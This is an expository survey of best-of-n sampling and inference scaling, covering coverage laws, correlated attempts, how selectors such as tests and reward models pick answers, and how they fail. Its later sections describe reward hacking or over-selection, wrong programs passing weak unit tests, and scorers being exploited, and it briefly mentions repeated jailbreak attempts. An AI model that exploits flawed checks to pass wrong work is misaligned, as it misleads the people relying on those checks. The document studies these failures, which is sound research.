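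∫ 99(1 − p)^98 (1 − p)^n dp = 99/(99 + n), for p from 0 to 1

| Attempts at each task | Unsolved if every task has p = 1% | Unsolved if p follows Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

The two columns start with nearly the same values because their tasks have the same average difficulty. They diverge as the easier tasks are solved. Tasks still unsolved after 100 attempts have an average p of 0.5%, and those unsolved after 1,000 have an average p of 0.09%. Progress is slow because the remaining tasks are the hard ones, not because the model has become worse at any of them.

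For large n, 99/(99 + n) is close to 99/n, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. This is a power law, meaning that multiplying n by a fixed factor divides the failure rate by a fixed factor. More generally, for a Beta(a, b) curve, the failure rate falls in proportion to n^(−a). As Bay and Yearick point out, halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at a = 1 and 16 times as many at a = 0.25.

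The same thing happens without a Beta distribution. After n attempts, a model has solved nearly every task whose p is well above 1/n and almost none whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/n. In the example, 9.4% of tasks have a p below one in a thousand, and 9.0% are unsolved after 1,000 attempts. When n is large, only the very hardest tasks affect progress, and their number determines how quickly it slows.

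#### How researchers found the explanation

In 2024, Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of coverage as a power law, log(coverage) ≈ a × n^b, with a and b fitted for each model and benchmark. The formula fitted most tasks well but fitted a set of formal mathematical proofs poorly. They also found that models in the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways, so going from one level of coverage to another took about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a stronger one. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) offered an early explanation of the curves, using a statistical model based on memorisation.

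Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed the account based on unequal difficulty in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used the earlier data on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems and plotted each problem separately. Progress on each problem was exponential, as the coverage formula predicts, even though the average over all of them followed a power law. They found the same pattern in attempts to jailbreak models. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

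The exponents they fitted rose with the size of the model, from 0.19 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.37 for one with 12 billion. The larger model therefore needs about 6.5 times as many attempts for each halving, and the smaller one about 36 times as many. (The quantity that halves is −log(coverage), which is close to the share of unsolved problems once most are solved.)

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why success rates would have this distribution. People who build benchmarks deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and researchers may be more interested in results that form neat curves. If so, the power law may partly reflect how people choose test problems, and success rates on everyday jobs could be distributed differently.

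The slowdown also depends on needing to solve every task. Someone who needs only one success, on any task, can avoid it by spreading the attempts across many tasks. If success rates are drawn from Beta(1, 99), 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen task all fail about 50% of the time. With one attempt at each of 100 such tasks, that falls to about 37%, the same as if every task had a success rate of exactly 1%.

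#### Predicting large n from small n

Testing 10,000 attempts at every task takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to predict coverage from fewer attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue that this matters for safety because a company serving hundreds of millions of people will see behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. The usual method is to plot coverage on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

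They identify several faults in this method. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. Coverage may also follow a power law only at large n, or not at all. Suppose the share of unsolved tasks is really 1/n + 0.01/n^0.1. Over the first ten attempts, this looks close to 1/n, which would leave 0.01% of tasks unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure would be 0.41%, about forty times as high.

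They instead estimate the spread of difficulty directly. They count the successes on each task, find the Beta distribution most likely to have produced those counts, and calculate coverage from it. They also give more of the attempts to the tasks that look hardest, since the easier ones have little effect at large n. Their predictions were consistently more accurate than those of earlier methods when compared with held-out data containing 10,000 attempts at each task.

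Even this can't show whether some tasks have a p of exactly zero. If any do, coverage levels off below 100%. A Beta distribution assumes that none do, so its predicted coverage approaches 100% on any set of tasks as n grows.

### When attempts aren't independent

Attempts that share a mistake are worth less than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a programming agent makes a plan and then writes many programs based on it. Half of all plans never produce a working program, and the other half give each program a 2% chance of working. A single program therefore works 1% of the time. If the agent makes a new plan for every program, 100 attempts will include a success 63% of the time. If all 100 follow one plan, they will include a success only 43% of the time, and more attempts can't raise that above 50% because half of all plans never work.

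The arithmetic is the same as for tasks of unequal difficulty, because in both cases a group of attempts shares an unknown success rate. The cases differ in practice because an agent can abandon a bad plan and start again but can't make a hard task easier.

*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, suggests thinking in terms of an "effective number of attempts". The idea comes from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household reveals less about a country than interviewing five strangers. If ρ is the correlation between any two attempts, from 0 for independent ones to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together, then

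effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about nine, and no number of attempts can count as more than ten.

Bay and Yearick show that this formula is exact for estimating an average success rate, but that it doesn't give coverage. In the shared-plan example, the correlation is about 0.01, so 100 attempts count as 50. Fifty independent attempts would have a coverage of 39%, below the true 43%. At 1,000 attempts, the effective number is 90, which gives a coverage of 60%, well above the true 50%. The formula is a useful reminder that attempts can overlap, but finding the coverage requires knowing what they have in common.

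When a program sends the same prompt repeatedly, the attempts are almost independent. Bay and Yearick analysed five separate runs of a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each run. If something about each run had affected all of its attempts, the success rate on a given problem would have varied between runs by more than chance would explain. It hardly did, and the estimated correlation between attempts in the same run was about 0.0007.

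Independent attempts can still be repetitive. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 90% of the time, most of its attempts will agree. The coverage formula accounts for this, because p on that problem is at most 10%. But anything that makes a model's answers less varied can lower p on the hardest problems, as a lower temperature made the chess sacrifice rarer.

Reinforcement learning may have this effect. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) measured how often answers repeated when Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each of 100 mathematics problems eight times. The rate was 58.3% for the original model at a low temperature and 83.3% after reinforcement learning. Some of the extra repetition was presumably harmless, since a model that is right more often will repeat the right answer more often. But the trained model's advantage was largest with a single attempt and shrank as the number of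 attempts grew.

In an invented example, a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time before training, and 90% and 0.1% of the time afterwards. Its average on a single attempt rises from 27.5% to about 45%, but its coverage with 100 attempts falls from nearly 100% to about 55%. The earlier model would therefore be the better choice for best-of-100 with a good selector.

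Attempts can also depend on each other in a helpful way. Suppose there are five equally likely approaches to a problem, and only one works. Five attempts that each use a different approach will always include it, but five independent attempts will include it only 67% of the time, because they usually repeat some approaches. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) tested methods in which the model produces each candidate with the others in view. The candidates varied more in both wording and calculation steps than those produced separately. The coverage formula doesn't apply to such methods, or to an agent that reads the error message from one attempt before making the next. When dependent attempts work well, fewer are needed than the formula predicts.

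## Whether a selector can recognise work better than the imitator's

Drawing more attempts makes it more likely that one of them is excellent, but this only helps if the selector recognises it. A selector trained on human judgements may be able to do this even if it judges no better than the people who made them, because people can often recognise work they couldn't produce. Most people can't pick a lock, for example, but they can see whether the door has opened.

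### When checking is easier than doing

In Sudoku, for example, solving a grid can mean trying many combinations of numbers, but checking a finished one only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. As grids get larger, the time every known method needs to solve the hardest ones grows very quickly, while the time needed to check a solution grows slowly.

A selector also has the advantage of hindsight. WebGPT had to choose which links to follow before reading the pages, but its reward model scored finished answers. Nakano and colleagues suggest this as one reason best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to a single imitated one only 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64.

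Checking is no easier than answering when both take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty probably can't pick the right year from ten guesses either. A forecast is hard to check because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### What different selectors can see

Suppose a model has written several programs that sort a company's invoices by date. The table lists possible selectors, roughly from best to worst informed.

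| Selector | What it has to go on | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What the program does with sample invoices | A date format that isn't in the samples |
| Model that predicts the test's result | The code and the sample invoices | A step whose effect it predicts wrongly |
| Reward model | The code, and patterns in what people preferred before | Tidy code that crashes |
| Another model as judge | The code, and its own knowledge of programming | A bug of a kind it doesn't know |
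| The imitator itself | The code, and the knowledge that produced it | The misunderstanding that caused the bug |

The order of the last three can change, since a strong judge may be better than a poor reward model. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a trustworthy selector. Its verdicts must match the truth, using it must take far less work than producing an attempt, and a model trained to fool it must fail. According to the paper, only formal checks, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, meet all three.

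In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model trained to predict programs' outputs ranked other models' solutions almost as well as running the tests did. Among small models, a separate checker worked better than one model that both wrote and checked solutions.

A selector can be useful even if its scores are only loosely related to quality. Suppose quality and scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ (1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated). An attempt that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in quality. Picking the highest score therefore achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect selector. With 100 attempts, a perfect selector gains 2.51 standard deviations and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains about 1.25, roughly what a perfect selector would gain with six attempts. *Proof-Carrying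 Cognition* confirmed the rule in a simulation, where a selector with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the possible gain from 4,096 attempts. The rule assumes that the selector is as reliable for extreme scores as for ordinary ones, but real selectors often aren't.

### WebGPT's selector

WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, is an early case in which raters compared selected answers with the demonstrators' own work. Most of its questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The raters saw each answer with the web passages it cited. To check the facts, they only had to decide whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues considered this less ambiguous and much easier than deciding whether a claim was true. But a model can earn good ratings by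 citing only the passages that favour its answer, and raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

Even with this help, a comparison took about 10 minutes on average, not much less than the 15 or so for a demonstration. At those rates, the selector took more human work than the imitator, with about 2,700 hours spent on the 16,000 comparisons that trained the final reward model and about 1,550 hours on the roughly 6,000 demonstrations.

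Raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the imitator's single answers 68% of the time. From these figures we can roughly estimate how the imitator would have done without a selector. By the formula that converts reward-model scores into preferences, the selected answers led the demonstrators' by 0.24 points and the single answers by 0.75. The single answers were therefore about half a point behind the demonstrators', and raters would have preferred them only about 37% of the time, compared with 56% after selection.

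Collecting more demonstrations would have been a slow way to get the same improvement. Doubling their number raised the imitator's score by about 0.13 points, as measured by a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. If that trend had continued, gaining 0.75 points would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

#### Selector error and rater noise

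A perfect selector with perfectly consistent raters would have reached 64/65, or about 98%, which is about 30 points above the 68% result. Some of that gap came from the raters, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time (counting it as half an agreement when one of them called a tie).

A simple model helps separate rater noise from selector error. Suppose the quality of the imitator's answers follows a bell curve, and a rater comparing two answers sees the true difference in quality plus a random error. Agreement of 73% then implies that the error has about the same standard deviation as the quality of the answers. Raters this noisy would still prefer a perfect selector's choice to a random answer about 94% of the time, because the best of 64 answers is usually much better. On these assumptions, rater noise explains about 4 of the 30 points and selector error the other 26. The reward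 model's scores would have had a correlation of only about 0.34 with quality.

This split depends on how hard the pairs were to tell apart. The researchers collected comparisons of answers from models of various sizes, and two answers from the same model may be closer in quality. If raters agreed on only 60% of such pairs, a perfect selector would win about 84% of the time, noise would account for about half of the shortfall, and the reward model's correlation with quality would be about 0.5. In either case, the selector missed at least half of the available gain.

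Rater noise also did harm indirectly, because the reward model learned from the same inconsistent judgements. Each doubling of the training comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

No selector could have corrected an assumption that nearly all the attempts shared. The researchers had the imitator answer "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. The reward model gave its highest score to an answer with the caveat that there is no typical American wedding.

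#### Marks instead of demonstrations

Judgements of its own answers improved WebGPT more than extra demonstrations probably would have. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for models that solve problems within a budget of H tokens. They compare training a model to copy n correct expert solutions with training it on marks for n of its own attempts. A solution earns more reward the sooner it reaches the right answer.

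In the worst case, copying falls short of the best possible result by an amount proportional to H/√n. Learning from marks has a shortfall proportional to H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from copying grows as √H while the shortfall from marks stays roughly constant, so the advantage of marks increases with the budget.

The proof requires the model's solutions to vary in reward, with a reasonable chance of one that is somewhat better than the model's average. It also limits the expert to solutions fairly similar to those the model might have produced. It doesn't assume that checking is easier than solving. In an experiment on mathematics problems, best-of-n with a verifier outperformed S1, a model trained to copy worked solutions, at a range of budgets.

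### Models that grade their own answers

An imitator could also select among its own answers, which would remove the need for human comparisons. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They define the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. In their illustration, a model answers an arithmetic problem five times and is right three times. It then accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 60% to 67%, a gap of about 7 percentage points.

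The researchers used models that had been pre-trained but not trained further, which makes them close to pure imitators. Each model answered every question 128 times and graded each answer once. On mathematics problems, small models gained nothing or did worse with nearly every self-grading method tested. Medium and large models usually gained a few points, especially if they explained their reasoning before grading. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gain grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pre-training.

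The gap also depends on which model writes the answers. In one test, a grading model labelled each answer to school mathematics problems correct or incorrect. When the smallest Qwen-2 model, with half a billion parameters, wrote the answers, its own grading raised accuracy by 3.4 points, which is unusual for a small model. Grading by the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, raised it by 24.9 points. When the largest model wrote the answers, its own grading raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and the smallest model's grading lowered it by 4.1 points. A better imitator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder for a selector to catch.

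On the trivia dataset Natural Questions, the Qwen-2 models were right between 7% and 41% of the time, and filtering by self-grading changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little. *The Future of Facts* (2026) partly contradicts this. In its experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at checking answers than producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

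More surprisingly, most models couldn't improve their Sudoku results by checking, even though the puzzles were only four squares by four. The largest Qwen-2 model did improve, with accuracy rising from 9% to 26%. A task can therefore be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular checker to check. Song's group suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but hardly any checked Sudoku.

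Work without right answers is harder to study. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) had models choose the best of their own creative writing drafts. The chosen drafts scored higher than a single draft, and the advantage grew with model size and the number of drafts. But another language model gave the scores, so the result may reflect models' shared taste more than readers' taste.

Self-grading is also a weak substitute for correct answers in training. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that models gained most when the last round of training used correct answers instead of their own grades. On open-ended reasoning, the models struggled to tell plausible but flawed solutions from correct ones. Song's group found that different ways of asking for a grade often disagreed, and that keeping only the answers that passed all of them usually improved accuracy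 slightly.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

A selector can also work on part of an attempt, before a mistake has any consequences. Zhang and Shah tried this with robot arms in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*. At the start of the task, one model looked at the camera image and planned a path across it for the robot's gripper, for example from a carrot to a plate. A second model, which had learned from demonstrations, controlled the arm and proposed five short sequences of movements at every step. The selector chose the proposal that stayed closest to the path.

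The researchers tested two control models on two tasks each, with 50 trials of every combination. Success rates were between 34% and 44% without the selector and between 56% and 60% with it. The paper gives the average improvement as 35%, but these rates imply about 21 percentage points. In simulation the average gain was 12.6 points, and using more than eight proposals made little difference.

The selector still needed a skilled imitator. A rival system that had no trained control model and chose among simple preset movements failed every time. The path also stayed fixed throughout the task, so the method might not work if objects moved unexpectedly.

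The robots' own successful runs were also useful for training. After retraining on 50 of them, one control model put the carrot on the plate in 70% of trials, compared with 65% after retraining on 50 human demonstrations. That is a difference of one trial in twenty, so the two kinds of data were about equally good.

These results show that selection improves on the imitator, but not that it can surpass the demonstrators. The study doesn't measure how often people succeed at the same tasks, though they would presumably succeed nearly every time at a task like putting a carrot on a plate.

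### Feedback, long attempts and parallel attempts

Newer models often work on a task for a long time and revise their answers, so they do some of the selecting themselves. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this selection depends on being told when an answer is right. They gave tasks from five benchmarks to six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they were told only that their answer had been saved. In the other, they were told whether it was correct or, for medical questions, how many points it had earned.

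The table gives averages over the six models. The middle columns show how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the last. The right-hand columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
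| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, and its only other statistically significant effect on success was on SWE-Bench Pro. One likely reason for the large effect on the exam is that the models had no tools and couldn't test their answers, whereas on FrontierMath and TerminalBench they could run code and see some of their mistakes. HealthBench doesn't fit this explanation, since the models had no tools there either. Its feedback may have been less useful because it was only a score, with no details of what was missing.

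These success rates all measure coverage, which means a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

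Ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark, but the gain was large only on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a model can answer a question without a long series of steps. On the other three, splitting the tokens helped only when the total was close to the maximum allowed, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models tended to benefit less. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one, though this result is based on only 12 problems.

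Part of the HealthBench gain may not be real. An answer counted as a success if its score passed a cut-off, and the language model that gave the scores was often wrong by a wide margin. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they were as likely to be too low as too high. But when one success in ten attempts is enough, a single score that is too high can turn a failure into a success, and scores that are too low on the other nine can't reverse it. The exam results are more reliable, because in a check of 2,186 wrong answers, the grader had accepted only one.

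Larger token budgets also improved results on some tasks much more than others. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised success on FrontierMath by about 12 points. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added only 0.3 points. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million, but every model was still improving when the budget ran out. Many attempts ended early because the researchers stopped any model that kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a different set-up might have gained more from the extra tokens.

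*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. The Humanity's Last Exam benchmark is a partial exception. Even without tools or feedback, increasing the number of tokens from 64,000 to 5 million raised the share of questions that models answered correctly at some point by about 8 percentage points, though the models would still have needed a way to tell which answers to keep.

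## What happens when the selector makes mistakes

Even a selector that rarely makes mistakes will accept mostly bad attempts if good attempts are rarer than the bad ones it passes by mistake. The same thing happens in medical screening, where most people who test positive for a rare enough disease are healthy, even when the test gives the right result for 99% of people.

### Tests that sometimes pass bad work

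Suppose a test passes every good attempt and also passes a fraction f of the bad ones. Of all the attempts an imitator makes, a share p are good and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are bad and pass. The share of accepted attempts that are good is therefore

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

This formula doesn't depend on n, the number of attempts. A program that keeps drawing until an answer passes will almost always return one eventually, but that answer is no more likely to be good with a limit of a million attempts than with a limit of ten.

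Suppose the test accepts 1% of bad attempts (f = 1%). If 1% of the imitator's attempts are good (p = 1%), about half of the accepted attempts are good. If p is 0.01%, only about 1% of them are, because the imitator needs 10,000 attempts on average to produce a good one, and by then the test will have accepted about 100 bad ones.

Passing a test with an f of 1% makes the odds that an attempt is good 100 times as high, whatever they were before. A second test with the same f would multiply them by 100 again, which would raise the share of good attempts in the harder case from 1% to about 50%. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, because a second test that misses the same faults as the first adds nothing.

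Even an imperfect test can greatly improve a poor imitator's results. If the test accepts 1% of bad attempts (f = 1%) and the imitator succeeds 1.5% of the time, 60% of the accepted attempts are good, so the imitator can match a demonstrator who succeeds at that rate. But it can't match one who succeeds 70% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

### The programming experiments behind this worry

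A few months after Brown and colleagues showed coverage rising over thousands of attempts, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) raised this objection in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, and extended versions of both sets add many more. They used the original tests as the selector and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests.

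The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several weak models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so more attempts could never bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak models understand the exercises less well and write fragile programs. But the formula predicts much the same pattern without this explanation. Even if every model's wrong programs were equally likely to pass the tests, a weaker model would have a lower p, so false passes would make up a larger share of its accepted programs.

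Most of the false passes came from exercises with poor tests. For example, one exercise asked for a function that picks the positive numbers out of a list. A model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. False passes also tended to be harder to read and to violate instructions about naming variables.

Accepting a bad program can do more harm than having no program, so Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted incorrect program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

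This is consistent with the formula, in which n has no effect on the quality of accepted work. The formula describes a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose p is 50% for half of a set of tasks and 0.1% for the other half, and f is 1% for all of them. The program stops work on a task as soon as an attempt passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
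|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 83% | 37% |

The program finishes nearly all the easy tasks within ten attempts. After that it is working almost entirely on hard ones, where about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. An answer that passes only after many attempts is therefore more likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit in this example is six attempts.

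The results varied between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, false passes became more common only slowly as attempts increased, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm. The researchers found no clear reason for this. The exercises were also short and the tests were poor. Selectors can do much better on other work. For example, the selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used on real software bugs captured most of the available gain, although it chose among only eight attempts.

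Stroebl and colleagues also point out that developers use the same procedure to produce training data, keeping the attempts that pass a test and training the next model on them. Incorrect attempts that pass the test then become examples for that model to copy.

### The highest-scoring wrong answer

Best-of-n with a reward model always has a highest-scoring attempt to return. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

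A selector's accuracy with two attempts depends on how often a typical right answer outscores a typical wrong one, while with thousands it depends only on the extreme scores. A selector can do well in one case and badly in the other, so there are four possible patterns.

| A right answer usually outscores a wrong one | The most extreme scores belong to | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises steadily |
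| No | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

The third pattern is over-selection, which researchers often call reward hacking. It can happen even when the reward model ranks most pairs correctly. Suppose one running club is faster on average, but speeds in another vary much more. If each club sends one random runner, the first club will usually win. If each sends thousands, the fastest runner will probably come from the second. Similarly, when the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves, a higher average for right answers makes accuracy rise at first as n grows, but a wider spread for wrong answers eventually makes it fall towards zero.

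Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point using the rule that the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Let gap be the amount by which right answers outscore wrong ones on average, and let σ_right and σ_wrong be the standard deviations of their scores.

1. The highest-scoring right answer is ahead by the gap, but the highest-scoring wrong answer gains (σ_wrong − σ_right) × √(2 log n) on it.
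2. The two are level when √(2 log n) = gap/(σ_wrong − σ_right).
3. Solving for n gives n* = exp(gap²/(2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)).

With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or 5.56, and n* is about 260. The result is very sensitive to the spreads. n* would be about 270,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2, and about 7 if it were 1.5.

The paper acknowledges that this is only a rough guide to the scale. The √(2 log n) rule overstates how extreme the best draw is, and the formula ignores how rare right answers are. If half of the attempts in the example are right, accuracy calculated directly peaks at about 71% at around 15 attempts, then falls to 64% at 260 attempts and 42% at 10,000. Accuracy starts falling long before n* but stays above 50% until long after it.

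Rare right answers are a more serious problem. If only 1% of attempts are right, selection in this example can never raise accuracy above about 2.6%, even though a right answer outscores a wrong one 73% of the time. No score is more than 2.7 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so even the most favourable score multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 2.7, whereas passing a test with an f of 1% multiplies them by 100.

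The researchers tested which pattern real reward models follow by using six of them to score attempts published by Brown and colleagues. The data had 10,000 attempts per problem and covered 2,878 problem-model combinations. Right answers had higher scores on average, but with most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers were more spread out, so over-selection may be common. Even when right answers have the more extreme scores, accuracy can improve slowly as n grows. If the scores follow bell curves, the remaining errors shrink roughly as a power of n, instead of exponentially as they would with a perfect selector.

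Yano's group also propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 attempts, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the program calculates n* and stops after that many attempts. On problems where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n declined, the rule gave better accuracy with fewer attempts. It gave no improvement on other problems, and it would mislead if the wrong answers had the higher average.

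Some scoring errors do no harm. In Wahi's example, a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors matter when they favour some attempts over others, and they matter most among the attempts that might rank first.

### Errors hidden in rare answers

A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about the few answers that selection tends to return. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a limit based on how rare good answers are, which they measure with a coverage coefficient, C. If the ideal is to give one particular answer and the imitator gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. A higher C is worse, and C isn't the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

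Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the imitator's attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing, there are cases in which the result falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

On a quality scale from 0 to 1, suppose ε is 0.04, which looks very accurate. With a C of 100, the guaranteed shortfall in the worst case is 0.1, because the average can hide a large error. The reward model could be exactly right about 99% of attempts and wrong by 0.4 about the remaining 1%, and ε would be 0.04. If that 1% is the ideal answer, the reward model may rank it below mediocre work. More attempts don't help, because they don't supply the missing information about quality.

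Best-of-n can come close to the best possible result with a suitable n, provided no good answer is too rare. Huang and colleagues prove that it gets worse beyond a certain n. Their remedy limits how much more likely a high score can make an answer. The program accepts an answer with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a cut-off, so it may return any of several high-scoring answers rather than always the top one. With this method, further attempts hardly change the result once n is large enough. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the remedy's accuracy rose and levelled off.

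Someone still has to decide how strict this limit should be. Yu and colleagues consider the method too cautious because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including better ones. They instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly on a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge.

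They tested this with a small Llama model that made up to 512 attempts at each question. The network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each pair of figures in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at 512 attempts.

| Questions | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
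| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model's scores and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Using the scores therefore made results worse on those sets, and on BIG-Bench Hard it eventually led to wrong answers nearly every time.

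Choosing the most familiar answer, like taking a vote, tends to throw away rare good ideas such as the chess sacrifice. Penalizing unusual answers makes selection safer, but it also makes it harder to find the exceptional attempts that could beat a demonstrator.

### When a few hundred comparisons aren't enough

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied how much training a selector needs before selection becomes safe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In one experiment, a model trained to copy ten scripted demonstrations proposed actions for a simulated robot arm, which had to open a drawer or slide a plate. At each step, a program added random noise to each of several copies of the proposed action, and a trained scorer picked one.

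Taking a single noisy action at each step earned 755 points on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With 16 copies to choose from and a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, scores fell to 530 and 375. On the plate task, selection already lowered the score with four copies. When the researchers trained the scorer on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single noisy action at every n they tried.

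Selection had little room to help in this experiment because adding noise to a good action generally makes it worse. Even a perfect scorer only matched the original imitated action's results of 898 and 1,111. The 2,000-comparison result therefore shows the selector undoing the harm done by the noise, not raising the imitator above its normal level.

Another of their experiments did leave room for improvement. The program compared 256 plans at a time, each covering the next 20 steps, and gave nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring ones. This raised the drawer result from 898 to 1,090 when the scorer was perfect. A scorer trained on 500 comparisons lowered the result to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs.

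The comparisons in these tests came from a program that made occasional mistakes. One of the researchers also compared 300 pairs of video clips by eye. A scorer trained on these judgements correctly predicted 97% of those held out from training, the highest accuracy of any scorer in the study. However, the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs.

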